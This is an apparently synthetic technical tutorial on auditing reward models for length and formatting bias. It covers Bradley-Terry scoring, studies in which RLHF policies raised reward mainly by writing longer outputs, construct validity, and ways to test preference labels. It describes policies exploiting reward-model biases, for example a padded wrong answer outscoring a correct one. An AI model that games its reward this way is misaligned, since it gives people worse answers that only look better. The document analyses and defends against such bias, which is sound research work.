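# How to test whether a reward model measures quality or only length and formatting

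## What reward models do, and what it means for one to be valid

A reward model is a neural network that takes in a prompt and a response and returns one number, the reward, which should be higher for better responses. Developers use the reward to train a language model, called the policy, or to pick the best of several of the policy's responses. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare responses, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the policy learns to write responses that score highly.

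*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for reward models, gives a small example of what can go wrong. A reward model called URM-LLaMa-3-8B scored three one-sentence answers to a question about Schrödinger's cat. The first answer correctly describes the cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and it scored 4.48. The second is identical except that it wrongly says "entanglement" instead of "superposition", and it scored 4.47. The third repeats the wrong answer and adds a closing clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, and it scored 4.66. The error lowered the score by only 0.01, while the extra clause raised it by 0.19, so a system that kept the highest-scoring answer would keep a wrong one. Liu and colleagues picked this prompt to illustrate the problem, and one prompt can't show how common the problem is.

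### From comparisons to a score

The raw material for a reward model is a set of preference pairs. Each pair has a prompt $x$, a response $y_c$ that an annotator chose and a response $y_r$ that the annotator rejected. The usual bridge from choices to scores is a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for analysing paired comparisons, and *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) still gives it as the standard formulation. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of response $y$, the Bradley-Terry model puts the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ at

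$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Take the cat answers and read their scores on this scale. The gap between the long wrong answer and the correct one is 4.66 − 4.48 = 0.18, and $\sigma(0.18)$ is about 0.545, so the model predicts that annotators would choose the wrong answer a little more than 54 times in 100. A gap of 1 would correspond to 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%.

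Training adjusts the network so that the choices annotators really made come out as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(R(x,y_c) - R(x,y_r)\big)\big]$$

averaged over all the pairs. If an annotator had chosen the correct cat answer over the long wrong one, the gap would be −0.18 and the loss 0.79. A tie costs 0.69, and a gap of 2 in the right direction costs 0.13. Training therefore pushes the chosen response's score up relative to the rejected one's. Nothing in the loss refers to the annotator's reasons. Any feature of the text that helps to widen the gap will lower the loss, whether that feature is factual accuracy or the number of words.

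The loss depends only on differences between the scores of responses to the same prompt. Adding 10 to all of those scores leaves it unchanged, so a score of 4.48 has no meaning by itself. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) built their reward model by adding a single-output layer to a language model that could already write summaries. They then shifted the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero.

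The policy is then trained to increase its reward $R$, minus a penalty of weight $\beta$ for drifting away from the model it started as. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result: at the optimum, the policy's probability for each response is proportional to its original probability times $e^{R/\beta}$. With an illustrative $\beta$ of 0.1, the 0.19 that the extra clause earned would multiply the odds of the padded wrong answer, relative to the short wrong one, by $e^{1.9}$, or nearly seven. A reward gap that barely shifts one predicted comparison can thus shift a trained policy a great deal. Best-of-n sampling draws n responses and keeps the one with the highest reward, so any gap between the top two, however small, determines which one it keeps.

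Some rewards involve no preference data. A rule-based reward comes from a fixed check, such as whether a program passes its unit tests or whether the last line of a solution matches a reference answer. An LLM judge is a general language model prompted to score or compare responses, either to evaluate a finished policy or to supply the reward. Researchers have mostly studied reward models and automatic evaluation metrics separately, but *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) points out that both assess the quality of outputs. We can ask what any of these scores measures.

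### How length entered the discussion

Surface traits were a problem in this line of work from the start. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied human feedback to summarisation, and the resulting models were "smart copiers" that lifted text from the source. A year later, Stiennon and colleagues trained policies to summarise Reddit posts. To limit the influence of length, they kept only posts whose original summaries were between 24 and 48 tokens long (a token is a word or piece of a word), but the policies still learned to write longer summaries. After a statistical control for length, the rate at which people preferred the policies' summaries to the reference summaries fell by about 5%, but it was still around 65% for the larger model, so most of the improvement remained.

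In a more telling check of the reward model itself, labelers made minimal edits to improve summaries. The larger reward model scored the edited version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% for a separate group of people. When the improving edits also shortened the summary, the figures dropped to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people. People were somewhat less likely to prefer an improved summary if it was shorter than the original, and the reward model showed the same tendency more strongly. The later *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) tried to address this during labeling by having labelers judge how well each summary used its length, so that a 200-token summary was held to a higher standard than a 100-token one.

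Many researchers then treated longer outputs as a side effect of the training algorithm. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) asked how much of RLHF's success came from longer outputs. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three preference datasets. In WebGPT, people compared long answers to questions. In Stack, upvotes on technical answers stood in for preferences. In RLCD, a language model wrote both the better and worse replies in a dialogue under contrasting instructions.

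| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean output length before and after RLHF, in tokens | 100 → 230 | 203 → 257 | 59 → 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2.0% | 53.4% | 27.2% |
| Win rate over the starting model, learned reward | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate over the starting model, length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |
| Correlation of length and reward among responses to one prompt | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
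| Reward model's accuracy on preference pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Accuracy of always choosing the longer response | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |

Singhal and colleagues calculated the second row by sorting outputs into buckets 20 tokens wide and comparing the average reward in each bucket before and after training. On WebGPT, reward hardly rose within buckets, so almost all of the gain came from longer outputs. The figure for Stack is higher partly because the starting model's answers were already close to the length limit and had little room to get longer.

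For the fourth row, Singhal and colleagues replaced the learned reward with a formula that scored responses only on how close they came to a target length. Policies trained on this formula did about as well as those trained on human or synthetic preferences, so by this measure the learned reward added almost nothing beyond length. This isn't enough to conclude that RLHF only made responses longer, because the win rates come from LLM judges standing in for human annotators, and such judges may themselves favour long answers. Also, sampling eight responses and keeping the longest won only 48% of comparisons on WebGPT and 52% on RLCD, so the length-trained policies had learned something besides length. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the drift penalty ruled out repetitive padding and pushed the policy to become more descriptive.

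*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee) defines length bias as a systematic tendency to favour longer responses by confusing verbosity with quality. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) found length-related bias in all five reward models it tested, but not always in that direction. An older model rewarded verbosity, while several newer ones, whose developers had curated the training data to remove that preference, penalised verbosity so much that short wrong answers to maths problems could outscore long correct ones. A test that checks only for a preference for long answers would miss the bias in those newer models.

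### Constructs, validity and reliability

Educational testers had the same argument about human graders. In 2005 a 25-minute handwritten essay became part of the SAT, an American college admission test, and critics soon complained that it rewarded length. One critic, Les Perelman, said that grading by length alone would give the right score over 90% of the time. Kobrin, Deng and Shaw, in *Does Quantity Equal Quality?*, examined 2,820 of the essays for the College Board, which runs the test. Two trained readers had scored each essay, for a combined maximum of 12. Word count correlated 0.62 with the combined score and accounted for 39% of its variation.

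The terms for interpreting such a result come from psychology, and the essay illustrates each one. Writing skill is a *construct*, a quality that testers can't observe directly and must infer from performance. *Construct validity* is the degree to which the evidence supports reading the score as a measure of that construct. *Reliability* is the share of the variation in scores that would recur if the measurement were repeated, say with a second pair of equally trained readers. *Convergent validity* is agreement between different ways of measuring the same construct, such as the essay mark and a teacher's assessment of a year's coursework. *Discriminant validity* is separation from measures of other constructs. If essay marks tracked general knowledge as closely as they tracked coursework, there would be reason to doubt that they measured writing in particular. *Method variance* is variation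 that comes from how the test works; for example, a student with quick handwriting gains on any timed handwritten paper, whatever its subject.

Reliability is easily mistaken for validity. Two readers who both skim and favor long answers will agree closely with each other, even though neither is judging quality. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) defines reliability as agreement between two attempts to measure the same trait by maximally similar methods, and validity as agreement between two attempts by maximally different methods. It adds that a test can fail by correlating too highly with measures it should differ from. A fixed reward model gives the same text the same score every time, but so does a word counter, so this consistency doesn't show that the model measures quality.

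Even the 0.62 has more than one possible explanation. The readers may have rewarded length, or a good argument may take room to develop, as Kobrin and colleagues maintain. They point to an essay of 220 words, well under the average of 290, that received 11 out of 12. *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) illustrates the general problem with an invented test whose scores correlate 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear that they have failed an exam. The test might measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition. Either would explain the correlation, so choosing between them requires evidence that would favor one over the other, such as whether the scores also correlate with students' career aims. For essays, Kobrin and colleagues similarly propose writing versions with the same topic and examples that differ only in length, and seeing how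 readers mark them.

Cronbach and Meehl meant this approach for qualities that have no fully adequate standard of measurement, and helpfulness is surely one. Human preferences are the obvious standard for a reward model, but they are fallible too. A fallible standard can still be a useful starting point. In Cronbach and Meehl's account, people first trusted thermometers because the readings roughly agreed with the sense of touch. Thermometers then proved so much more regular, for example in measuring melting points, that people stopped treating touch as the standard. People could in principle come to trust a reward model in a similar way, but only through evidence beyond the labels it was trained on. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) makes the corresponding case for benchmarks of language model capabilities.

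### Why accuracy on preference pairs cannot settle the question

Developers usually report a reward model's accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score. Two reward models can have the same accuracy while measuring different things. Suppose a test set has 100 pairs, and the better response is longer in 80 of them. A reward model that counts words gets 80 right. One that ignores length and judges substance correctly four times out of five also gets 80 right. The difference is clear in the 20 pairs where the better response is shorter. The word counter gets none of those right, and the other model gets about 16.

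The real datasets in Singhal and colleagues' study had a milder imbalance, but the reward models still relied on it heavily. On WebGPT, the reward model was less than six percentage points more accurate than always picking the longer response. When they removed training pairs until length favoured neither side, accuracy on WebGPT fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, barely above guessing, though some of that drop may come from having less data. In the overwhelming majority of the training pairs that the reward model got wrong with the greatest confidence, it had scored the longer response higher.

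Formatting can reveal which response is preferred even more completely. Benchmark builders often save money by taking the better response from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. Liu and colleagues criticise this practice because the two models also differ in style. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) measured how well style distinguishes the two models in training pairs of this sort. A simple classifier used only features such as bold text and hash marks, excluding length, to predict which of two models had written an answer to a maths problem. It scored 83% for one pair of models and 100% for another, where 50% is chance and 100% is perfect separation. On pairs like the latter, a reward model could achieve perfect accuracy from formatting alone.

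Collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help. As Lamparth and colleagues explain, many different reward functions fit the same preference data, whatever the sample size, and a spurious feature can be indistinguishable from a relevant one. Accuracy also does not measure the size of the gaps between scores. Multiplying every score by ten leaves accuracy unchanged, but a policy trained on those scores at the same $\beta$ may come out very different. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), which compared reward models of several sizes under one training recipe, found that accuracy on the RewardBench benchmark was a useful but not always reliable predictor of training results. Vulnerability to exploitation mattered more. The policy tended to raise its reward by writing longer outputs when trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model, while output length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter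 one.

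## Defining quality and the surface traits to separate from it

"This reward model measures helpfulness" is too vague to test. A testable claim specifies the prompts and responses it covers, the quality the score should track, the surface traits that might stand in for that quality, and how much those traits may affect the score. For example, a tester might claim that when the policy answers factual questions, more accurate and complete answers score higher, and that between two equally accurate and complete answers, neither extra words nor formatting raises the score. A tester who writes this down before looking at any scores can't later reinterpret a preference for long answers as a preference for thorough ones.

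### Helpfulness, correctness, verbosity and honesty

*HELPSTEER* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023) is an Nvidia dataset in which about 200 annotators in the United States rated responses from 0 to 4 on five attributes. Its annotation guidelines give working definitions of three terms needed here. *Helpfulness* is how useful the response is overall, and a response that fully matches the spirit of the prompt gets a 4. *Correctness* means that the response keeps to the facts, makes no mistakes and covers everything the prompt requires. *Verbosity* ranges from short and direct to wordy or highly detailed, judged against what the user would expect.

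The definition of correctness combines accuracy with coverage. In one example from the guidelines, the task is to summarise a passage about blue light in two sentences. A response that only copies the passage's opening sentence gets 1 out of 4 for correctness and 0 for helpfulness, even though the sentence is accurate. Longer responses usually cover more, so a reward that tracked only length could correlate with these correctness ratings without detecting any errors. It is safer to rate accuracy and coverage separately. A later dataset in the series, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), has one checkbox for incorrect information and another for missing key information.

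Length and verbosity also need to be separated. Length depends only on the text, and a program can count it. Verbosity is the amount of detail relative to what the prompt asks for, a definition from HelpSteer2 that *CDR-Bench* (2026) still uses. If the prompt is a yes-or-no question, "yes" is succinct, while a response that also restates the question as a statement and explains the answer is verbose. Two responses of the same length can therefore get different verbosity ratings if they answer different prompts.

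Under the original guidelines, a response can earn a verbosity rating of 4 through repetition or through rich and insightful detail, so a high rating is not necessarily a criticism. To measure padding, a tester needs a narrower signal, such as the *HelpSteer3-Preference* checkboxes for repetition and irrelevant information.

HelpSteer has no rating for honesty. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes honesty from accuracy, which it defines as the correctness of a model's beliefs. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), the benchmark elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether the model contradicts them under pressure to lie. Larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

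A reward model receives only the text of a response, not its author's beliefs, so it gives a sincere mistake and a deliberate lie the same score if the wording is the same. A full test of honesty therefore requires evidence about what the policy believes. But one part of honesty is visible in the text, which is whether the response expresses more confidence than the evidence supports. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models counts being calibrated as part of honesty, according to thezvi's *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*. A workable definition is that an honest response asserts nothing its author believes to be false and claims no more certainty than the evidence supports.

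### Counting surface traits

Most language models format their answers in Markdown, which marks headings, bold text and lists with plain symbols. This makes many surface traits easy to count.

| Trait | What to count | Complication |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Tokens, or characters | Models divide text into tokens differently, so use one tokeniser throughout |
| Paragraphs | Blank lines between blocks of text | Some models also put blank lines between list items |
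| List items | Lines that start with a bullet or number | Counting lists instead of items treats 3 items and 30 alike |
| Headers | Lines that start with hash marks | Hash marks also start comments in some program code |
| Bold text | Double asterisks | Each bold phrase has two markers |

*Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* counts characters, paragraph breaks, bold markers and exclamation marks, and measures the share of a response's tokens that also appear in the prompt. *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, by Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, counts tokens, headers, bold elements and lists in answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between the answers of two models. LMArena's follow-up, *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, adds emojis and a five-step sentiment scale from very negative to very positive.

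Raw differences in length can mislead. Li and colleagues divide the difference by the combined length of the two answers:

$$d = \frac{\ell_A - \ell_B}{\ell_A + \ell_B}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 20 tokens, as do answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but $d \approx 0.02$ for the first pair and $d \approx 0.33$ for the second. So $d$ reflects how different the answers look to a reader better than the raw token difference does.

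Counts of exclamation marks, bullet points or headers also depend on a response's length. As Lamparth and colleagues point out, a very short response has no room for many of them, so a tester can't vary the counts freely while holding length fixed. A tester can instead record only whether a trait is present, as *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) does for lists. The paper also studies jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, none of which can be measured well by counting symbols. Vagueness is only partly a surface trait, because replacing a specific claim with a general one changes what the response tells the reader.

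### When a longer answer is better

Suppose a user asks, "Is 91 a prime number?" A complete answer is "No, 91 = 7 × 13." A definition of prime numbers, a history of methods for finding them and an offer of further help would make the response longer without answering the question any better.

Suppose the user asks for the capital of every US state. A complete answer names 50 states and 50 capitals, so it needs at least 100 words. Up to that point, a longer answer is usually better because it contains more of what the user asked for, and a valid reward should rise too. Words after the fiftieth capital are extra. A list is also a sensible format here, though it would be pointless for the question about 91. Li and colleagues give a less obvious example, a reasoning question where writing out the steps may make an answer both longer and better.

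Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, turn this intuition into a decomposition. They assume that the quality of a response $z$ to an instruction $x$, in the eyes of an annotator $e$, has two additive parts:

$$Q_e(z \mid x) \propto D_e(z \mid x) + H_e(z \mid x)$$

$D$ is *desirability*, the probability that the annotator will accept the response. It reflects qualities such as correctness, consistency and the absence of toxic language, and by definition does not depend on length. $H$ is *information mass*, the amount of information in the response. Hu and colleagues measure it by conditional entropy, which is roughly how unpredictable the text is given the instruction. $H$ increases when a response adds new material but barely changes when it repeats a paragraph.

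They tested the split with GPT-4 as both the writer and the judge. Repeating a response three times tripled its length but left its information mass the same. These repeated responses won fewer than half of their comparisons with ordinary ones. Answers prompted to be long and full of broad, unrelated details, with similar information mass, also won well below half. In a separate experiment that varied the amount of information, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, which beat concise ones. On the AlpacaEval benchmark, a prompt asking for detailed, relevant and logical answers raised GPT-4's win rate against its own ordinary answers from 50% to 70.16%.

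These results are good evidence that GPT-4 was not simply counting words, but weaker evidence that the extra information deserved its reward, because GPT-4 was the only judge in these comparisons and may rate detail more highly than users do. Entropy doesn't measure whether information is relevant. A biography of the mathematician Eratosthenes, for example, would add a lot of irrelevant information to the answer about 91. This scheme has to count irrelevance as lower desirability, so a tester who adopts the split still has to judge separately what the prompt called for.

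### How much effect length may have

The strictest standard is that a surface trait should have no effect on the reward. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) apply this standard to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. They compare responses that are identical except for one pattern, such as bold text, and expect an unbiased reward model to choose the version with the pattern about 50% of the time. This target is sensible for decorative bold text, which can be removed without changing the words, but it works badly for length, because the longer response must contain something extra. If the extra text is repetition, a good reward model should score the longer response lower, but the 50% target would count that as bias. A reward model that correctly gave more credit for listing 50 capitals than for listing 30 would also fail.

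A bad reward model can also meet the 50% target. One that picked at random would meet it, and so would one that favored long answers for simple questions and short answers for complex ones, if the two errors cancelled out on average.

Fein and colleagues adopt a more forgiving standard. They want length to have no effect on reward when correctness is held fixed, so that verbosity alone never makes a reward model prefer a wrong answer, but they do not aim for "global length neutrality". They apply this standard to school maths problems, whose answers can be expanded or compressed without becoming wrong. The standard is clear there, but on other prompts it depends on what "correctness" includes. If it means only that every statement is true, a list of 10 capitals and a list of 50 are equally correct, and a reward model that preferred the full list would fail. Holding coverage fixed as well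 removes that problem. But a reward model would still fail if it preferred a full explanation to a bare final number when a pupil had asked for help understanding the method.

A reward model can show no length effect and still fail to measure quality. A model that gave the same score to "No, 91 = 7 × 13" and to the same sentence followed by 300 words of number theory would pass the test, although most users would rather have the short version. A model that scored right and wrong answers the same at any length would also pass, so the result means little without checking that the model scores correct answers above wrong ones.

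Bharadwaj and colleagues take human preferences as the benchmark. For each of $N$ pairs, they compare a base response with a version that exaggerates one trait. Let $\Delta s_i$ be the score of the exaggerated version minus the score of the base version, and let $h_i$ be 1 if a majority of people preferred the exaggerated version and 0 otherwise. With $\mathbb{1}$ equal to 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 when it does not, their two measures are

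$$\text{Skew} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0], \qquad \text{Miscalibration} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,\mathbb{1}[\Delta s_i > 0] - h_i\,\big|$$

Skew is how often the reward model scores the exaggerated version higher, and miscalibration is how often its choice differs from the human majority's. An ideal reward model would have zero miscalibration and a skew close to the human one. Both measures are necessary. Suppose people prefer the longer response in 50 of 100 pairs, and the reward model scores it higher only in the other 50. Both have a skew of 50%, but they disagree on every pair.

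A looser version would require only that length raise the reward no more than it raises people's ratings. A reward model that penalised long answers more than people do would then pass. That is a real possibility, because corrections for length bias often overshoot, according to work by Bu and colleagues that Fein and colleagues cite.

Either version inherits the faults of the people who supply the comparison. A reward model will pass if it copies their preference for longer responses they only skimmed, and it will fail if it catches a factual error they missed in the longer response. Zhang and colleagues also argue that even a formatting bias found in human preferences can cause trouble in training, because a policy can exploit the bias more easily than it can improve its content.

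No single standard suits every trait. Requiring that a trait have no effect on the reward makes most sense for decoration that carries no meaning. For length, it makes more sense to hold accuracy and coverage fixed and then judge separately whether any extra material is useful. Comparing the reward model with human raters helps interpret any remaining effect, provided the raters are careful enough to serve as a reference.

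### What makes a trait spurious

Lamparth and colleagues give a formal definition. Let $Q(x,y)$ be the true quality of response $y$ to prompt $x$, which they call the true reward, as opposed to the score a reward model gives. Let $\phi_1, \dots, \phi_K$ be features of the response that a tester can measure, such as its word count or number of headers. Let $\mu$ be the distribution of prompts and responses in the audit set, the collection on which the tester examines the reward. Feature $\phi_i$ is spurious with respect to $Q$ on that distribution if

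$$\mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[Q \mid x, \phi_1, \dots, \phi_K\big] = \mathbb{E}_{\mu}\big[Q \mid x, (\phi_j)_{j \neq i}\big]$$

In words, given the prompt and all the other features, knowing $\phi_i$ does not change a response's expected quality. If it does, the feature is *structurally relevant*.

Whether a feature is spurious depends on which other features are in the list. For the question about state capitals, a tester might record the word count and the number of correct capitals. If answers with the same number of correct capitals are equally good at 110 and 150 words, word count is spurious. If the tester leaves the number of correct capitals off the list, word count becomes relevant, because longer answers tend to name more capitals. The result also depends on the audit set. If every response in it named all 50 capitals, word count would be spurious again, even with the number of capitals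 off the list.

Length is hard to classify even with a good list of features. Lamparth and colleagues describe it as partly informative because it contributes to quality through comprehensiveness but also accompanies hedging and sycophancy. Their definition classifies whole features, so it usually counts length as relevant and has no category for a trait that helps for the first 100 words and is padding after that.

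Preference data can't distinguish quality from surface traits. If the response that correctly names more capital cities is always the longer one, and annotators always choose it, their choices are equally consistent with preferring correct answers and preferring length. Pairs in which the shorter response correctly names more capitals would show which feature annotators favour, but not whether they are right to favour it, because a label records only which response they chose.

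The source of the labels also matters. In work that Lamparth and colleagues cite, a rule of preferring neutrality over information matched 58.0% of the relevant human labels in the PRISM dataset but only 40.8% in Chatbot Arena. A tester who inferred what quality means from the labels would reach opposite conclusions from the two datasets. Lamparth and colleagues note that finer distinctions require additional evidence, such as controlled interventions or trusted quality labels.

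Whether an edit should change the verdict also depends on the criterion. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) says that an edit $T$ preserves the construct for a criterion $c$ if the correct verdict $y^*$ stays the same, $y^*(Tx, c) = y^*(x, c)$, for every item $x$ under consideration. Rewriting a casual answer in formal language preserves the construct if the criterion is whether the answer's claims are well calibrated, but not if the criterion is tone. The size of an edit doesn't reliably show whether it preserves the construct. Changing "in this basin" to "in all basins" alters only two words but turns a limited claim about a method into a sweeping one, while rewording a whole paragraph may leave its claims intact. When an edit is meant to change the correct verdict, Chen and colleagues have human annotators confirm that it does, because using a language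 model for this would mean testing one model against another model's output.

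## Checking whether the human labels already favour length and formatting

Developers train a reward model on preference labels and usually validate it on more labels from the same source. If the annotators favour long or heavily formatted responses, a reward model that does the same will match both sets of labels better. Suppose annotators compare 100 pairs of responses, choosing the more accurate response in 80 pairs and a less accurate one in the other 20 because it is longer. A reward model that always scored the more accurate response higher would match 80% of the labels. One that had also learned when length sways the annotators could match all of them, so a developer who compared the two models on validation accuracy would keep the biased one.

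A tester can check whether the labels favour length and formatting before running the reward model. With little more than the response pairs and their labels, the tester can predict the labels from surface traits, count which response wins when only one has a given trait, and fit a regression that includes style. All three checks measure an association between style and choice, but they can't show that annotators chose badly, because the longer response is sometimes better.

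### Predicting the labels from surface traits

The first check is to train a simple classifier on surface traits alone and record how many held-out labels it gets right. Chen and colleagues built three such classifiers. One used only the number of tokens, and another used strings of three to five characters. The third used ten counts and rates of features such as punctuation, line breaks, digits and hedging words like "might". They tested each classifier on held-out data, and retrained it on shuffled labels to confirm that its score fell to about chance.

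*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions. One of the label sets consists of people's votes between different models' answers to those questions. In the other sets below, the label depends on how the benchmark's builders made each pair. The classifier received both responses in each pair and predicted which one was labelled as better, so guessing would score 50%.

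| Label set | Source of labels | Pairs | Labels recovered | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% | 0.35 |
| RewardBench | Construction of the pair | 2,985 | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| RewardBench 2 | Construction of the pair | 5,926 | 62.4% | 0.25 |
| RM-Bench | Construction of the pair | 3,981 | 54.7% | 0.10 |

The last column is Cohen's kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. For MT-Bench it is (0.674 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5), or about 0.35. Chen and colleagues summarise their results as 55% to 67% agreement across five public sets, but the fifth set, HelpSteer2, has no pairwise figure because it contains ratings of single responses. Surface traits predicted those ratings poorly, with a kappa of 0.07.

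The MT-Bench figure doesn't mean that style decided two-thirds of the votes. Guessing would get half of them right, and some answers are both better and longer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that strings of characters also carry some content, so their broadest classifier used more than style. They leave open whether the result shows that people's preferences on this task are largely for length. A tester should report the length-only classifier separately, because its success is the hardest to attribute to anything other than length.

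RewardBench shows that correcting for length can end up favouring shorter responses. According to Chen and colleagues, its builders tried to keep chosen responses no longer than rejected ones. In the released set, always picking the shorter response is correct 59.7% of the time. A reward model that penalises length would score higher as a result, and Fein and colleagues found that several newer reward models do penalise it. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports that RewardBench also has a formatting clue: the chosen answers to its maths problems appear in a LaTeX box, while the rejected answers follow the heading "# Answer". RM-Bench came closest to chance. Its builders wrote every response in three styles, which makes style a poor guide to the label.

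At the other extreme, a classifier correctly predicted 99.6% of the labels in a dataset of scientific claims that some of the same researchers had helped build. Each label recorded which process had produced the text, and that process also determined the text's style.

To judge how much a label set can reveal, Chen and colleagues subtract the best surface classifier's agreement with the labels, $a_{\text{imp}}$, from the agreement that people reach, $a_{\text{hum}}$:

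$$VP = a_{\text{hum}} - a_{\text{imp}}$$

Suppose a fresh group of people would match 80% of the labels and a surface classifier matches 67%. Chen and colleagues call the difference, here 13 percentage points, *validation power*. A reward model could demonstrate more than sensitivity to style only within those 13 points. Chen and colleagues calculate the difference from chance-corrected agreement rather than the raw percentages used here.

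These figures don't carry over from one dataset to another. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on one dataset and tested it on another in the only two of 20 combinations where the label formats allowed it, and κ was only 0.16 and 0.11. Much of what the classifiers had learned was specific to one dataset, so a tester needs to run the check on the labels that the reward model will use. The test should also take the same form as the validation. On RM-Bench, κ was 0.22 when the classifier saw one response at a time and 0.10 when it saw pairs.

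### Counting which response wins

A classifier's overall score doesn't reveal which traits matter. To examine one trait, a tester can set aside every pair in which both responses have it or neither does. If the chosen response alone has the trait in $n_c$ of the remaining pairs, and the rejected response alone has it in $n_r$, the trait's win rate is

$$w = \frac{n_c}{n_c + n_r}$$

A rate of 50% means that the trait and the choice are unrelated in these pairs.

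Bharadwaj and colleagues did this count on 2,500 pairs from Skywork's preference data, which developers have used to train many open reward models. A response won 65.5% of the time when it was the only one in the pair with structure, such as a list, and 54.4% of the time when it was the only one with jargon.

The precision of these rates depends on how many pairs differ on the trait, which can be far fewer than 2,500. With 500 such pairs, the standard error would be about 2.2 percentage points, and 54.4% would be roughly two standard errors above an even split. With 100 pairs, the standard error would be 5 points, and the same result could easily be chance. The rate for structure would differ clearly from an even split in either case.

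Bharadwaj and colleagues say that humans picked the chosen responses, but *HelpSteer3-Preference* notes that Skywork's collection combines datasets labelled by people with others labelled by language models. Some of the preference for structure may therefore come from labels made by earlier models. A tester who knows where each label came from should do the count separately for people and models.

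The size of an imbalance in the labels also doesn't predict the size of the bias in the reward. Bharadwaj and colleagues tested four reward models trained on the Skywork data, using pairs rewritten to differ mainly in one trait. The reward models disagreed with the human majority in only about 15% of pairs for structure, where the labels were quite lopsided, but in more than half for jargon, where the labels were nearly even. This is possibly because jargon in ordinary responses tends to accompany technical detail that annotators value. When the rewriting isolated jargon, people favoured it less than the training annotators had.

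Annotators for *HelpSteer3-Preference* justified each choice in a sentence or two, and Nvidia searched these justifications for words associated with qualities such as verbosity and correctness. Words about verbosity appeared in 31.2% of them, and words about correctness in 49.4%. The verbosity figure was 38.0% for programming tasks, probably because the guidelines asked those annotators to check whether the code had enough comments. It was 21.7% for multilingual tasks, but those justifications were also much shorter, so any keyword was less likely to appear.

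The list of verbosity words includes both "concise" and "detailed", so the 31.2% figure measures how often annotators mentioned length or detail, but not whether they preferred more or less of it. Counting words for brevity and words for detail separately, and comparing each kind with the length of the chosen response, would be more useful. This would still rely on annotators knowing and reporting their real reasons, but someone swayed by a neat list may sincerely write that the response was clearer.

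A preference for certain lengths or formatting can come from the annotation guidelines. Nvidia told its annotators to generally prefer responses that were easier to read because of their paragraphs, lists or tables. Major differences in readability and formatting could justify the strongest rating, "much better". If two responses seemed tied, annotators were told to lean slightly towards the shorter one. Labels collected this way should favour helpful formatting, and a reward model that learns this preference is following the developer's definition of quality. It is a problem if the model also rewards lists that don't help the reader.

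As with the essay readers, annotators can agree closely and still share a bias. The *HelpSteer3-Preference* labels have a weighted κ of 0.89, but Nvidia calculated this after keeping only the three annotations per pair that agreed most and dropping pairs where even those differed widely.

### Fitting a regression with style covariates

Counting treats one trait at a time, although structured responses are often longer too. A regression can estimate several effects together. Li and colleagues did this for Chatbot Arena by adding style to the Bradley-Terry model that ranks its language models. If model A's answer meets model B's, the probability that A's answer wins is

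$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big)$$

where $\beta_A$ and $\beta_B$ are the strengths of the two models, $z_k$ is the difference between the answers on style trait $k$, and $\gamma_k$ is the weight that voters appear to give that trait. For length, $z$ is the relative difference $d$ defined earlier, and the other traits are the Markdown counts.

A tester checking the labels needs the $\gamma$ values rather than the $\beta$ values, which are used to rank models on a leaderboard after adjusting for style. Suppose the $\gamma$ for length is 2. An answer twice as long as its rival has $d = 1/3$, so it would win with probability $\sigma(2/3)$, or about 66%, if the two models were equally strong.

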